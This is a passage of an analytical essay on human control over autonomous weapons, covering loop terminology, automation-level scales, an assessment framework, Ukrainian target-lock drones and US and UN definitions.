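*Operationalising human control*, an article on the military website Grounded Curiosity, disagrees with Wood and argues that human input in earlier phases can't substitute for control while the weapon is in use. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, shares the worry that the user neither knows nor chooses the specific target. The user knows only the state of the area at the last check, and this information gets out of date. Ekelhof gives the example of insurgents who use a hospital as a command centre. A week later they may have moved on, and local people may have started to return to the building.

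A rough model shows how time, area and civilian presence combine. Call any change a problem if it would have led the planners to forbid an attack on a radar, such as a family taking shelter beside it. Let *r* be the number of new problems per square kilometre per hour, *A* the area, and *T* the number of hours since the last check. The expected number of problems is then *rAT*. If they arise independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is

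1 − e^(−*rAT*).

For the munition over the coast, *T* reaches five hours by the end of the search, because the survey is two hours old at take-off, the flight takes one hour and the search takes two. The table uses invented values of *r*, 0.0001 where there are few civilians and 0.001 where there are many.

| Area | Hours since the last check | Chance of a problem, few civilians | Chance of a problem, many civilians |
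|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 km² | 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 400 km² | 1 | 4% | 33% |
| 400 km² | 5 | 18% | 86% |

These are the chances that a problem exists somewhere in the area. The chance that the munition hits it is lower, because the munition may find a different radar or none at all. Real changes also don't arrive at a steady rate, since one evacuation order can put thousands of people on the road in an hour. The model is still useful for comparing plans. Area and time affect the risk equally, so a planner who doubles *T* can keep the risk the same by halving *A*. A long search of the whole square where few civilians live is less risky than a search of a quarter of it where many do.

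When the target moves, delay also enlarges the area the weapon must search. Deveraux describes an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which the US Navy had in the 1980s but never fired at an enemy. It flew towards a ship beyond the horizon and then searched the waters the ship could have reached in the meantime. A ship travelling at 50 km/h can be anywhere within 25 km after half an hour, an area of about 2,000 km², and anywhere within 50 km after an hour, an area of about 7,900 km². If the last check was made when the ship was sighted, doubling the delay quadruples the search area and multiplies the expected number of problems by eight.

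Some forms of control exercised before launch remain effective much longer than others. If engineers have tested how reliably the munition recognises a certain radar, their results are about as good at 05:00 as they were at midnight, unless the enemy changes the signal. The planners' knowledge of where people are goes out of date fastest. An enemy who understands the munition can deliberately make that knowledge outdated sooner by parking a radar next to a school.

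*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests that commanders could write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system, much as patients write advance care directives to tell doctors what to do if they later can't decide for themselves. Commanders would first watch the system in simulation, slowed down if it acts within milliseconds and sped up if it patrols the ocean for weeks, so that they could follow its behaviour. This would give them time to deliberate and leave a record for later inquiries. But a doctor can see the patient and notice that the instructions don't fit, whereas no one can check the commander's directive against the situation when the munition finds a radar. The directive would therefore improve the original decision without keeping it up to date.

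The ICRC and SIPRI's joint report *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* recommends controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on the environment where people use it, and human supervision. The ICRC (2022) separately suggests confining these weapons to objects that are military by nature and to situations without civilians. A radar hunt over an uninhabited desert would meet both conditions, and Wood and his critics would disagree mainly about whether anyone still had to supervise it. They would disagree less about a hunt over a populated coast, because under Wood's own rule that precautions should grow with time and distance, the air force would need a recent survey, a small area and a short search, and shouldn't launch without them.

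### DiNapoli's alternative to the loop

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using "the loop" and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting. He objects that people can define the loop however they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it if the loop is keeping a safe distance. He also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the human does, so even an operator who isn't paying attention counts as being in the loop. He also thinks the phrase draws attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the system, and makes the machine seem central and the human an addition.

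He illustrates the neglect of designers with the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The US Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Civilian investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but the people responsible for that system faced no known consequences. This case involved steering rather than targeting, but the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 also had causes that predated the crews' last decisions.

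The complaint about the missing minimum is the most serious, because choosing a different boundary for the loop would not supply one. Writers can deal with the shifting boundary by saying which loop they mean, and whether the phrase puts the machine at the centre is mostly a matter of emphasis.

DiNapoli defines control as generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise it as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father walking in a park with his own child and a neighbour's. The father has taught his own child to stop at the road, so a word is enough, but he may have to grab the other child's hand.

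DiNapoli acknowledges that two of these roles are the human in the loop and the human on the loop, so he has extended the loop vocabulary more than he has replaced it. The extension is worthwhile, but more control in one role can make up for less in another only up to a point, because the roles prevent different errors. For example, more testing of the munition's seeker can't reveal who will be standing beside a radar at 04:00. DiNapoli notes that the ICRC doubts whether control during development and deployment can make up for its absence when the weapon attacks.

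One of DiNapoli's own examples supports that doubt. An autonomous drone follows a group of enemy fighters through a city. Because it is programmed to obey the laws of war, it waits until they turn into a quieter street before it fires, killing them and several civilians. The civilian deaths may be lawful, but the group was a block away from open ground, where the drone could have killed only the fighters. DiNapoli uses this case to show why war needs human control. It also shows the limits of control by designers, because the program did what they intended.

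Critics say that "meaningful human control" is no clearer than the words it would replace. Eklund, in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concludes that nobody has defined it well enough to base regulation on it, and governments have not agreed on a definition. The rival definitions in DiNapoli's table can give different results for the radar hunt. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, requires full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Article 36 and the ICRC also require some ability to intervene. The radar hunt fails all three definitions because nobody can contact the munition. It might meet the CNAS definition, which requires informed decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators. DiNapoli rejects the requirement for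 an ability to intervene as too narrow, but his own test leaves the answer open, because the planners shaped the outcome when they drew the square but could not influence it afterwards.

He replies that law often works with vague standards, such as the "reasonable person" courts refer to and the "feasible" precautions the laws of war require, and that practice gradually defines them. This fairly answers anyone who wants a precise formula. But courts defined the reasonable person through a great many published judgments, while targeting decisions are mostly secret and seldom reach a court, so the meaning of "meaningful" may develop far more slowly.

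Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose a more practical approach based on "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task, and the "then" part states which of five levels of human control the law requires. For example, the rules might allow attacks on radars in an empty desert with only control before launch, but require a person to approve each attack near a town. People would still disagree about the rules, but the disagreement would be about which conditions weaken control exercised before launch.

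In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object to the word "control" because they think it implies managing a machine's every move. They prefer "command", by analogy with officers who state their intent and let subordinates work out how to achieve it. The analogy is weakest when circumstances change during the radar hunt. A good subordinate who learns of a ceasefire at 03:30 understands that the order no longer serves its purpose, but the munition goes on searching.

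### Re-entering the loop

Suppose headquarters learns at 04:00 that refugees are crossing the square. Under the current plan, nobody can act on that information. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp propose that states build autonomous weapons with pathways for a commander to take back control. Unlike a supervisor on the loop, this commander would not have to watch the weapon constantly, and could intervene after learning something its sensors can't detect.

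Their example is a Soviet officer who declined to report an incoming missile attack, although his computers rated the warning highly reliable. The warning was false, and his decision may have prevented a nuclear war. But he had been in the loop from the start, so the case is better evidence for human judgement than for having a human re-enter the loop.

Re-entry would help most with changes that happen over minutes or hours. If staff surveyed the square again at 04:00 and could recall the munition, their information would be an hour old when the search ended. In the model, the chance of an undetected problem in the populated version of the square would fall from 86% to 33%. The new survey would be useless without a way to recall the munition. Re-entry would also do little about a bus that arrives during the final dive, when the veto window may be too short.

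Engineers can already build something close to this. The Mini Harpy, a later munition, carries a camera as well as a radar seeker. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes the maker as saying that operators keep control until the last moment and can stop the attack at any stage. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) also lists the ability to abort and attack again. But this control depends on a working radio link, which an enemy may jam.

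Jensen and Sharp also connect re-entry with responsibility, arguing that commanders can't be responsible for an errant weapon if they have no means of turning it off. Wood's soldier is a good counterexample, since a soldier who throws a grenade can't recall it but is still responsible for throwing it. The commander who launched the munition is likewise responsible for the size of the square and the age of the survey. With a recall switch, the commander is also responsible for what they do on hearing about the refugees.

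Commanders may be reluctant to use the switch. Jensen and Sharp expect people to distrust their own judgement when it conflicts with a system that has usually been right, and they want states to encourage intervention when circumstances call for it. They would excuse justified interventions that turn out badly, but hold people responsible for unjustified ones that make things worse. These aims conflict. An officer who recalls the munition by mistake may lose an aircraft to a radar it would have destroyed, and will have to explain why, whereas one who doesn't intervene can say that the system was working as approved. A military that wants its officers to use the switch will have to investigate failures to intervene as seriously as mistaken interventions.

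## How to assess the degree of autonomy in a targeting system

The Mini Harpy's operator can stop an attack until the last moment while the radio link works, but not once an enemy jams it. The munition may therefore go from having a human on the loop to having nobody in control within minutes. Because one label can't describe the whole flight, an assessment has to record the conditions under which a person controls each step of the engagement.

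### Why one label misleads

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, identify at least three meanings of "autonomy": the machine's relationship to a person, which phrases like "human in the loop" describe, the machine's complexity, and the task it performs. These vary independently. A toaster and a landmine both use simple switches and work without supervision, but a mine that goes off in error can kill someone. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. They add that the levels of autonomy that different writers define rarely match, and that a 2012 Defense Science Board study abandoned levels.

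The percentage of a cycle that is automated can mislead in the same way, because it doesn't show which decisions people still make. According to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says that automation covers up to 95% of the cycle for intercepting enemy drones, while the operator still picks the target. Another system might automate only half of its cycle, including target selection, and leave people to launch the interceptor and assess the result. It would have a lower percentage but give people less control over what it hits.

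Which stage of the cycle is automated also matters. Lundgren and Wood compare a machine that tracks a target that a person has identified with one that finds a target and leaves the tracking to a person. They consider the first much less worrying. In the second case, the person may carefully track a vehicle that the machine wrongly selected.

### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people use remote-controlled vehicles to search the seabed and recover objects. They described ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Their table ran to three pages, so most writers use a shortened version along these lines:

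| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if its program calls for it |
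| 10 | Acts without involving the person |

Human-in-the-loop control is level 5 on the scale and human-on-the-loop control is level 6. The scale is useful because it clearly separates the two and shows that approval is only one of several ways to involve a person.

The steps between levels are uneven, however. Moving from level 4 to level 5 changes who carries out the attack, but at both levels nothing happens if the operator does nothing. At level 6, the system attacks unless the operator stops it. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. This information comes too late to prevent a mistaken attack, but a commander who receives it may be able to hold back the next munition.

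The shortened table also weakens the requirement at level 6. In the 1978 version, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action, whereas the shortened one requires only a limited time. A system that gives a supervisor eight seconds to stop a mistaken launch, when the supervisor needs 12, is at level 6 by the shortened description but not by the original.

*Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, explains that Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. They never meant the scale to guide design, so it is a little unfair to criticise it for failing at that. But people do use it to rate systems, and a single scale also wrongly implies that more automation always means less human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) separates the two and argues that designers should aim for high levels of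 both. In missile defence, for example, when software classified the 900 m/s missile in one second instead of five, the supervisor had four more seconds to stop the launch.

### Levels for each function

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced a single autonomy rating with a separate level for each of four functions, which parallel Boyd's steps. The name of the third function, "decision and action selection", includes both the "decide" of OODA and the "select" that replaces it in OOSA.

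In the first valley, the munitions acquire and analyse information with almost no human help. If an officer must approve each attack, selection is at level 5, and the dive that follows is highly automated. If the commander switches to a veto, selection moves to level 6 and the other three functions stay at the same levels. Reporting the four levels separately describes the system much better than averaging them.

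The model also makes it easy to overlook how much the software decides during analysis, before a person selects anything. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, but the model's levels don't show whether the officer can check the machine's label.

Lundgren and Wood offer a template that can cover any set of functions. Their starting definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the usual one, but it is limited to machines and still applies to a weapon with a temporary fault. The user then adds "autonomy of level n" in "functions x, y, z", choosing the functions from the OODA loop or the six phases of the targeting cycle. The user can also specify whether the weapon targets people or objects, whether it can move, and whether it works in a swarm. The Harpy would be an anti-materiel weapon with a high level of autonomy in finding,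 tracking, selecting and engaging radars. A drone that homes on a vehicle chosen by its operator would have a high level of autonomy only in tracking and engaging.

This helps keep people from arguing about different weapons under one name. But Lundgren and Wood don't define the levels that *n* stands for, which leaves the hardest part to the user. The template also has only one *n* for the whole list of functions, so a system with different levels in different functions needs a separate entry for each.

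A more important limit is that the template describes what a weapon can do, which may differ from what its crew allows it to do at a given time. Lundgren and Wood intend this and reject definitions that depend on the purpose of a deployment. In their example, missile-armed drones on a reconnaissance flight find enemy positions, and their human overseers switch them to a mode for reconnaissance and strikes. It would be odd if the drones became autonomous weapons at that moment and stopped being so on the flight back. Defining weapons by capability is right for deciding which ones a rule covers, but someone investigating a particular strike still needs to know which mode the drones were in and who changed it.

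### Five questions for each step

None of these tools records how long a person has or what that person knows. A more complete assessment can use Boyd's steps, or the phases of the targeting cycle, and ask five questions about each:

1. Who performs the step, a person or a machine?
2. What happens if the person does nothing?
3. How long does the person have to act?
4. What information does the person have that doesn't come from the machine?
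5. Can anyone change the arrangement during use, and if so, who?

Each set of answers should describe one engagement in one mode. If the weapon has two modes, or works differently without a radio link, the assessor should answer the questions separately for each case. For the third question, the assessor should compare the time available with the time the person needs, including time lost to other requests.

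The fourth question is the hardest to answer, because a second opinion can look independent when it isn't. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, provides a way to measure this. The paper is about software security, where one AI model may write code and a similar model may check it, but the mathematics also fits a classifier and an operator. Let *b* be the chance that the classifier wrongly flags an object, and *t* the chance that the operator would miss such an error. Both vary from object to object. The proportion of objects that end in a mistaken attack is

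average of (*b* × *t*) = (average *b*) × (average *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive when the classifier and the operator tend to be wrong about the same objects. Suppose that, of the 950 objects in the first valley that aren't lawful targets, half look nothing like launchers and half are long lorries. The classifier never flags the objects that look nothing like launchers, and the operator would miss only 10% of any errors among them. The classifier wrongly flags 4% of the lorries, which gives the same 19 wrong flags as before, and the operator misses half of those.

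The operator's average miss rate is 30%, so an assessor who assumed that the operator's errors were independent of the classifier's would expect 5.7 mistaken attacks. The actual number is 9.5, because all of the classifier's errors involve lorries and the operator misses half of these. Ghanem divides the checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on errors that testers planted independently. Here the ratio is 50% to 30%, or about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the operator's errors were independent of the classifier's.

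This ratio depends on both the operator and the machine. The same operator might be a good check on a radar classifier but a poor one on a camera. Ghanem adds that people who read the machine's classification before forming their own view no longer judge independently of it. An assessor therefore needs to know what the operator's screen shows first, as well as which sensors the system uses.

### Four weapons compared

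The table below applies the questions to four typical arrangements. It splits the first question into three, because finding a target, selecting it and carrying out the attack may fall to different parties. The radar-hunting munition is one that nobody can contact after launch.

| Question | Remotely piloted aircraft with software-proposed targets | Close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Radar-hunting loitering munition | Drone that homes on a chosen target after losing its link |
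|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds and identifies the target? | Software proposes it and a person checks | The gun | The munition | The operator, through the drone's camera |
| Who selects it? | A person | The gun | The munition | The operator |
| Who carries out the attack? | A person releases a missile, which may guide itself | The gun | The munition | The drone |
| What happens if the person does nothing? | No attack | The gun fires | The munition attacks a match | No attack before the operator marks a target; once the link is lost, the attack continues |
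| How long does the person have? | Often minutes, but less when requests pile up | Seconds | Hours before launch, nothing afterwards | Until the link fails, then nothing |
| What independent information is there? | Other sensors, reports and maps, if the crew uses them | The ship's other sensors, if there is time to consult them | The last survey of the area | Perhaps a second drone, but often only the same camera |
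| Can anyone change the arrangement? | Only if the system has another mode | Yes, the crew can stop the gun or change its mode | No | Not after the link fails |
| Level at target selection | 4 or 5 | 6, but 7 or higher in effect against fast missiles | 10 | 1 |
| Position of the human | In the loop | On the loop, but in effect out of it against fast missiles | Out of the loop | In the loop for selection, out of it for the last stretch |

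The first four questions have the same answers for the gun and the munition, but the ways a person can reduce the danger differ. The gun's crew can watch the sky and switch the gun off when a friendly helicopter approaches, whereas the people who launched the munition can rely only on the area and time they chose earlier.

The remotely piloted aircraft looks safest in the table, but its good entries depend most on what the crew does. If nobody consults the other sensors and each check takes a few seconds, the entries for time and information become much worse, even though the label stays the same. The information entry matters because, according to ARI, a recognition model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do poorly on pictures of Russia or Germany and might give no warning that it was failing.

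The homing drone has the widest spread of levels, from 1 for selection to the top of the scale for the final steering. Averaging them would put the drone in the middle, close to the levels where an operator approves or vetoes an action, although its operator can do neither during the final steering.

### Homing drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's forces now use many drones of this kind, mainly because Russian jamming cuts the link between drone and operator. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, describes the process. The operator flies the drone, finds a target on the video and marks it for the guidance software, which follows the object in the camera image and corrects the drone's course. If jamming interrupts the video or the commands, the drone keeps flying towards that object.

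Soldiers call this "target lock". According to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, it covers the last seconds of the flight, and the company The Fourth Law sells the TFL-1, a module that adds it to various drones. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons from the fighting for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, calls target lock very useful. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can point its antenna away from the satellite, so the link may fail at the moment of attack even if nobody is jamming it.

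The answers to the five questions show that the operator observes, orients and selects the target, and the drone carries out only the last step, acting. This is much like firing a missile that guides itself after launch. The drone doesn't meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the specific vehicle.

The earlier the link fails, the more control the operator loses. If a drone flying at 30 metres per second loses its link 300 metres from a target vehicle, it flies without operator control for 10 seconds, in which a person on foot can cover about 15 metres. If the link drops 3 km away, the drone flies without operator control for 100 seconds, and the same person can cover 150 metres. A family that was well clear of the vehicle when the operator marked it could be next to it on impact. The software might also lose the vehicle behind a building and pick up a similar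 one on the other side, in effect selecting a new target by mistake.

Reports on these weapons often don't specify the kind of recognition involved. Ukraine's defence ministry says that another drone, the LITAVR, has a guidance system that "identifies the target" and steers to impact. HuffPost reports that it identifies the *selected* target. If the drone only finds the operator's target again, it is using target lock. If it can identify a target that no operator has marked, the logic of the scale's third row no longer helps, because the machine is selecting the target.

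Some uses seem to go further than target lock. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in lorries and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases, the type of aircraft and the routes, but on Ukraine's account these drones may have selected the individual aircraft to attack.

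An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a clearer case of target selection passing from the operator to the drone. The operator guides the drone to an area and loses contact, and the drone then searches for a target and identifies it by itself. In the table, this drone would move from the homing column to the radar-hunter's, though it uses a camera instead of a radar seeker. The expert warns that an error on a 200 km flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians, and thinks operators will remain necessary for some time.

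These accounts disagree about how common such uses are. Zhluktenko says that every system now on the battlefield has a human in the loop to a considerable degree, and Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that people still fly the drones manually while neural networks handle the last stretch. But another expert quoted by UNN sees AI selecting and recognising targets in practically every published video of long-range strikes on Russian logistics. They may be describing the same drones, since a pilot who chooses a road and lets the software find a lorry on it is in the loop for the mission but perhaps not for the engagement.

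Wreckage can help to partly settle such questions. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI, and unencrypted object-recognition software that they could read. A drone with target lock might carry the same computer, so the hardware alone doesn't show that the machine chose the target. Readable code is better evidence because it can reveal what the drone was looking for and whether it could attack without an operator marking a target. To establish what happened in a particular strike, investigators would also want a record of the last commands the drone received.

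### Borderline cases

The boundary between on the loop and out of the loop is unclear even when all the facts are known. Nathan Reitinger's encyclopedia entry *Warfare* calls the difference one of degree rather than kind. He gives the example of a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in a certain area, which he classifies as out of the loop because it selects and engages targets by itself once activated. One could also say that a human supervises the gun, since a commander can switch it off.

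The degree of autonomy can be measured by how often a human has time to stop the system before it fires. Suppose a sentry gun has 100 engagements, and in 70 of them the commander hears about the target early enough to switch the gun off before it fires. The commander is on the loop for those 70 and out of it for the other 30. With a faster gun or a less alert commander, the commander might be on the loop for only 10. Switching the gun off after the first shot still has some value, because it prevents later ones.

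Reitinger's claim holds only as long as some engagements leave enough time. Users cannot stop an attack by a munition that has no radio, however well trained they are. Approval and veto also differ in kind, because the choice between them determines what happens when nobody responds.

The five questions are more reliable than the labels, as Reitinger's classification of a self-aiming rifle shows. The rifle may choose when to fire, but only after a person selects the target. Reitinger classes it as on the loop, whereas by the definitions used here it has a human in the loop for selection, like the homing drone. The answers to the five questions would be the same under either label.

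#### A switch from approval to veto

Many weapons can change category when an operator changes a setting. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had defensive systems with supervised automatic modes by 2015. ARI wants human approval to be the default setting, with full autonomy as an exception for particular missions. Under such a rule, a system's degree of autonomy in practice would depend largely on who may make the exception and how easily.

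Switching from approval to veto can itself be dangerous. Suppose that 32 of the 64 requests from the first valley are still waiting for an answer when the commander makes the change. If the new mode applies to them, all 32 attacks go ahead unless the supervisor stops them. With the usual mix, 9 or 10 of them are mistakes. Nobody has decided to attack any of the 32 objects, and the commander may only have wanted to speed up later engagements. Designers could avoid this by applying the new mode only to new requests and still requiring approval for the old ones.

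Patriot crews had a related problem in 2003, when an order to ready the launchers removed the only thing keeping an automatic system from firing. An assessment should therefore cover the switch between modes as well as the two modes themselves. It should record who can make the switch, whether everyone concerned can see the current setting, and whether losing the link would prevent anyone from changing it back. It should also rate the weapon in the least restrictive mode that its crew can select without permission. A weapon that normally needs approval to fire, but that a lieutenant can set to automatic with one button, offers less assurance than one that needs a general's permission to make the switch.

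#### An approver who never refuses

An officer who approves every request is still formally in the loop, and the weapon still holds fire if the officer leaves. But while the officer is present, the results are the same as if the weapon attacked on its own. An assessor can't discover this by asking whether the weapon needs approval to fire or what it does when the officer is absent. A record of past approvals may or may not reveal it.

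In the first valley at the loose threshold, an operator who refuses 80% of the mistaken requests and 10% of the correct ones would refuse about 31% of all requests. If requests are independent, this operator has less than a one in a thousand chance of approving 20 in a row. An operator who has approved 20 in a row is almost certainly not checking requests in the same way.

An assessor could learn very little from the same record if the software were much better. Suppose only one request in a thousand is mistaken, and a careful operator refuses 80% of the mistaken requests and none of the others. There is a 45% chance that this operator will approve a thousand requests without a refusal. The operator's record would then look the same as that of someone who approves everything without checking.

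Testers can tell the careful operator from the one who approves everything by planting mistakes, as Ghanem's ratio requires. They could mix 50 false requests into an exercise and count how many the operator refuses. The careful operator would refuse about 40, and the other would refuse none. During live operations, the system would have to block any weapon release on the false requests, and each one would take time away from a real target. Exercises don't take time away from real targets, but operators who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

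## How military directives and treaty talks use the distinction

Officials classify weapons mainly by what the machine can do, because they have to decide which rules apply long before anyone can test a weapon's operators with planted mistakes. The United States has done this since 2012 through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. In September 2026, a UN expert group agreed on its own description of lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon that attacks unless a supervisor stops it counts as autonomous under the directive, and almost certainly under the UN text.

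### The American categories

The current US Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, as usually defined, selects and engages targets without further intervention. This category "includes, but is not limited to" weapons that an operator supervises, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The 2012 definition, reproduced in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, described these supervised weapons as ones that people can override but that need no human input after activation.

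| Category | Who selects the target | Nearest loop position | Extra review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person | In the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, though an operator can override it | On the loop | Yes, except for some defensive weapons |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Out of the loop | Yes, unless it is non-lethal |

The directive therefore mainly divides weapons between "in" and "on" the loop. Its first category is broader than human-in-the-loop control, however, because a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need approval before each attack. The CBU-105 is in this category, and so would be a Ukrainian drone that loses its link after target lock. The 2012 version of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that a lost link would not lead them to attack targets nobody had selected.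 Under this rule, the drone could continue towards the vehicle it had locked onto but could not search for another.

In 2023 the department removed the word "human" before "operator" in the directive, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. This change has little effect because, as Sari notes, the directive defines an operator as a person. The directive does not cover landmines, according to the summary in GlobalSpec's catalogue of standards, so American officials don't have to settle whether a mine selects its targets.

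### Which supervised weapons escape senior review

Every American weapon goes through testing and legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that research, prototypes and early experiments need neither approval.

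The main exemption is for supervised weapons that protect people at close range. Under the 2012 rules, these could defend bases and crewed platforms such as ships against attacks that were too fast or too numerous, as long as they did not select humans as targets. Phalanx is the standard example. The 2023 version added supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, if they attack equipment, not personnel. The analyst Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the robot dog.

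Horowitz thinks the exemption is reasonable because the ordinary reviews are good enough for types of weapons that militaries have used for decades. But the exemption covers many of the weapons whose supervisors have the least time to veto an attack. Limiting it to equipment targets also protects people less than it seems to, since a crewed aircraft counts as equipment. Both aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 would have met that condition. An additional review by senior officials might not have prevented those deaths, because the Army had not acted on similar misclassifications in Patriot's tests. But it would have required the officials to decide whether to accept the problem.

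### Judgment without a loop

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Horowitz explains as an informed human decision before force is used. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't appear in the directive, because its drafters left it out on purpose. American officials still often say that policy requires a human in the loop, which Horowitz calls a myth.

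Horowitz imagines an aircraft firing a missile in an area where radios don't work. The missile turns on its seeker, finds an enemy aircraft with image-recognition software and destroys it, and nobody can overrule it after launch. He counts two human judgments in this case, a commander's decision to authorise force and an operator's decision to launch. With Phalanx, the second judgment is the operator's decision to switch on the automatic mode.

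Unlike Horowitz, Mako and Al-Thani write in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that under the same policy, commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override the system when necessary. Horowitz is the better authority, and the definition supports his reading. There would be no reason to list operator-supervised weapons as only one type of autonomous weapon if every type had to allow an override.

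Like DiNapoli, Horowitz wants officials to stop talking about the loop, because people confuse the loop of a single engagement with the chain of command above it. But he rejects DiNapoli's replacement, "meaningful human control," which the US government has long opposed because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. Horowitz makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where he finds "in the loop" awkward but defensible. A 2022 policy commits the government to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions about those weapons.

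His statement that a human always authorises lethal force and approves the mission weakens his own standard. If that is true of every weapon, the requirement for human judgment excludes none of them, unless "informed" adds a further condition. A commander who sends munitions into the second valley without knowing how few lawful targets it holds has authorised the attack but is hardly informed. A reviewer can therefore usefully ask what the commander has to know, which the word "appropriate" leaves open.

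The distinction also affects contracts. Mako and Al-Thani describe a dispute in which the Pentagon resisted Anthropic's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for any lawful use. The Pentagon then made an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy requirements for human control. If Horowitz is right about the directive, a company that relies on it is promised appropriate judgment, a standard that a weapon with nobody in the loop can meet.

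Horowitz noted in 2025 that the Trump administration could revise or replace the directive. In May 2026, Mako and Al-Thani still described the 2023 version as the basis of American policy.

### The wording the UN experts agreed

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group had a mandate to draft "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Paragraph 25 of its final report, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system in one sentence, broken down below.

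| Words in paragraph 25 | Effect |
|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | Includes sensors and software outside the weapon itself |
| "is capable of" | Makes the test what the system can do |
| "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Requires the system to be able to perform all three functions |
| "in a way that results in loss of life" | Limits the text to systems that can kill |
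| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | Leaves out systems that need a person to act before they attack |

The group as a whole agreed to this wording. Earlier versions were drafts by the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who was still proposing changes to paragraph 25 on 31 August, according to the document list from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). A week after the session, he told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But he called paragraph 25 a "working characterization", and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the whole text as non-binding.

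Before the states adopted the text without a vote, the chair also explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the loss of life. On this reading, a weapon's purpose or main function is irrelevant. The group had considered proposals to define weapons that way but had not adopted them. When the chair invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, mostly about other paragraphs. His reading is therefore strong evidence of what the states understood, but they agreed only to the text, not to his explanation.

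A weapon under veto seems to fall within those words, because it can identify, select and attack without intervention if the supervisor does nothing. It still has that capability when a supervisor does stop it. A government could argue that constant supervision is a form of intervention, but then a supervisor who never touched the controls would have intervened in every attack. A weapon that can attack only with a person's approval falls outside the wording. But if a weapon also has an automatic mode, as Patriot does, the chair's reading covers it even while its crew is approving every shot.

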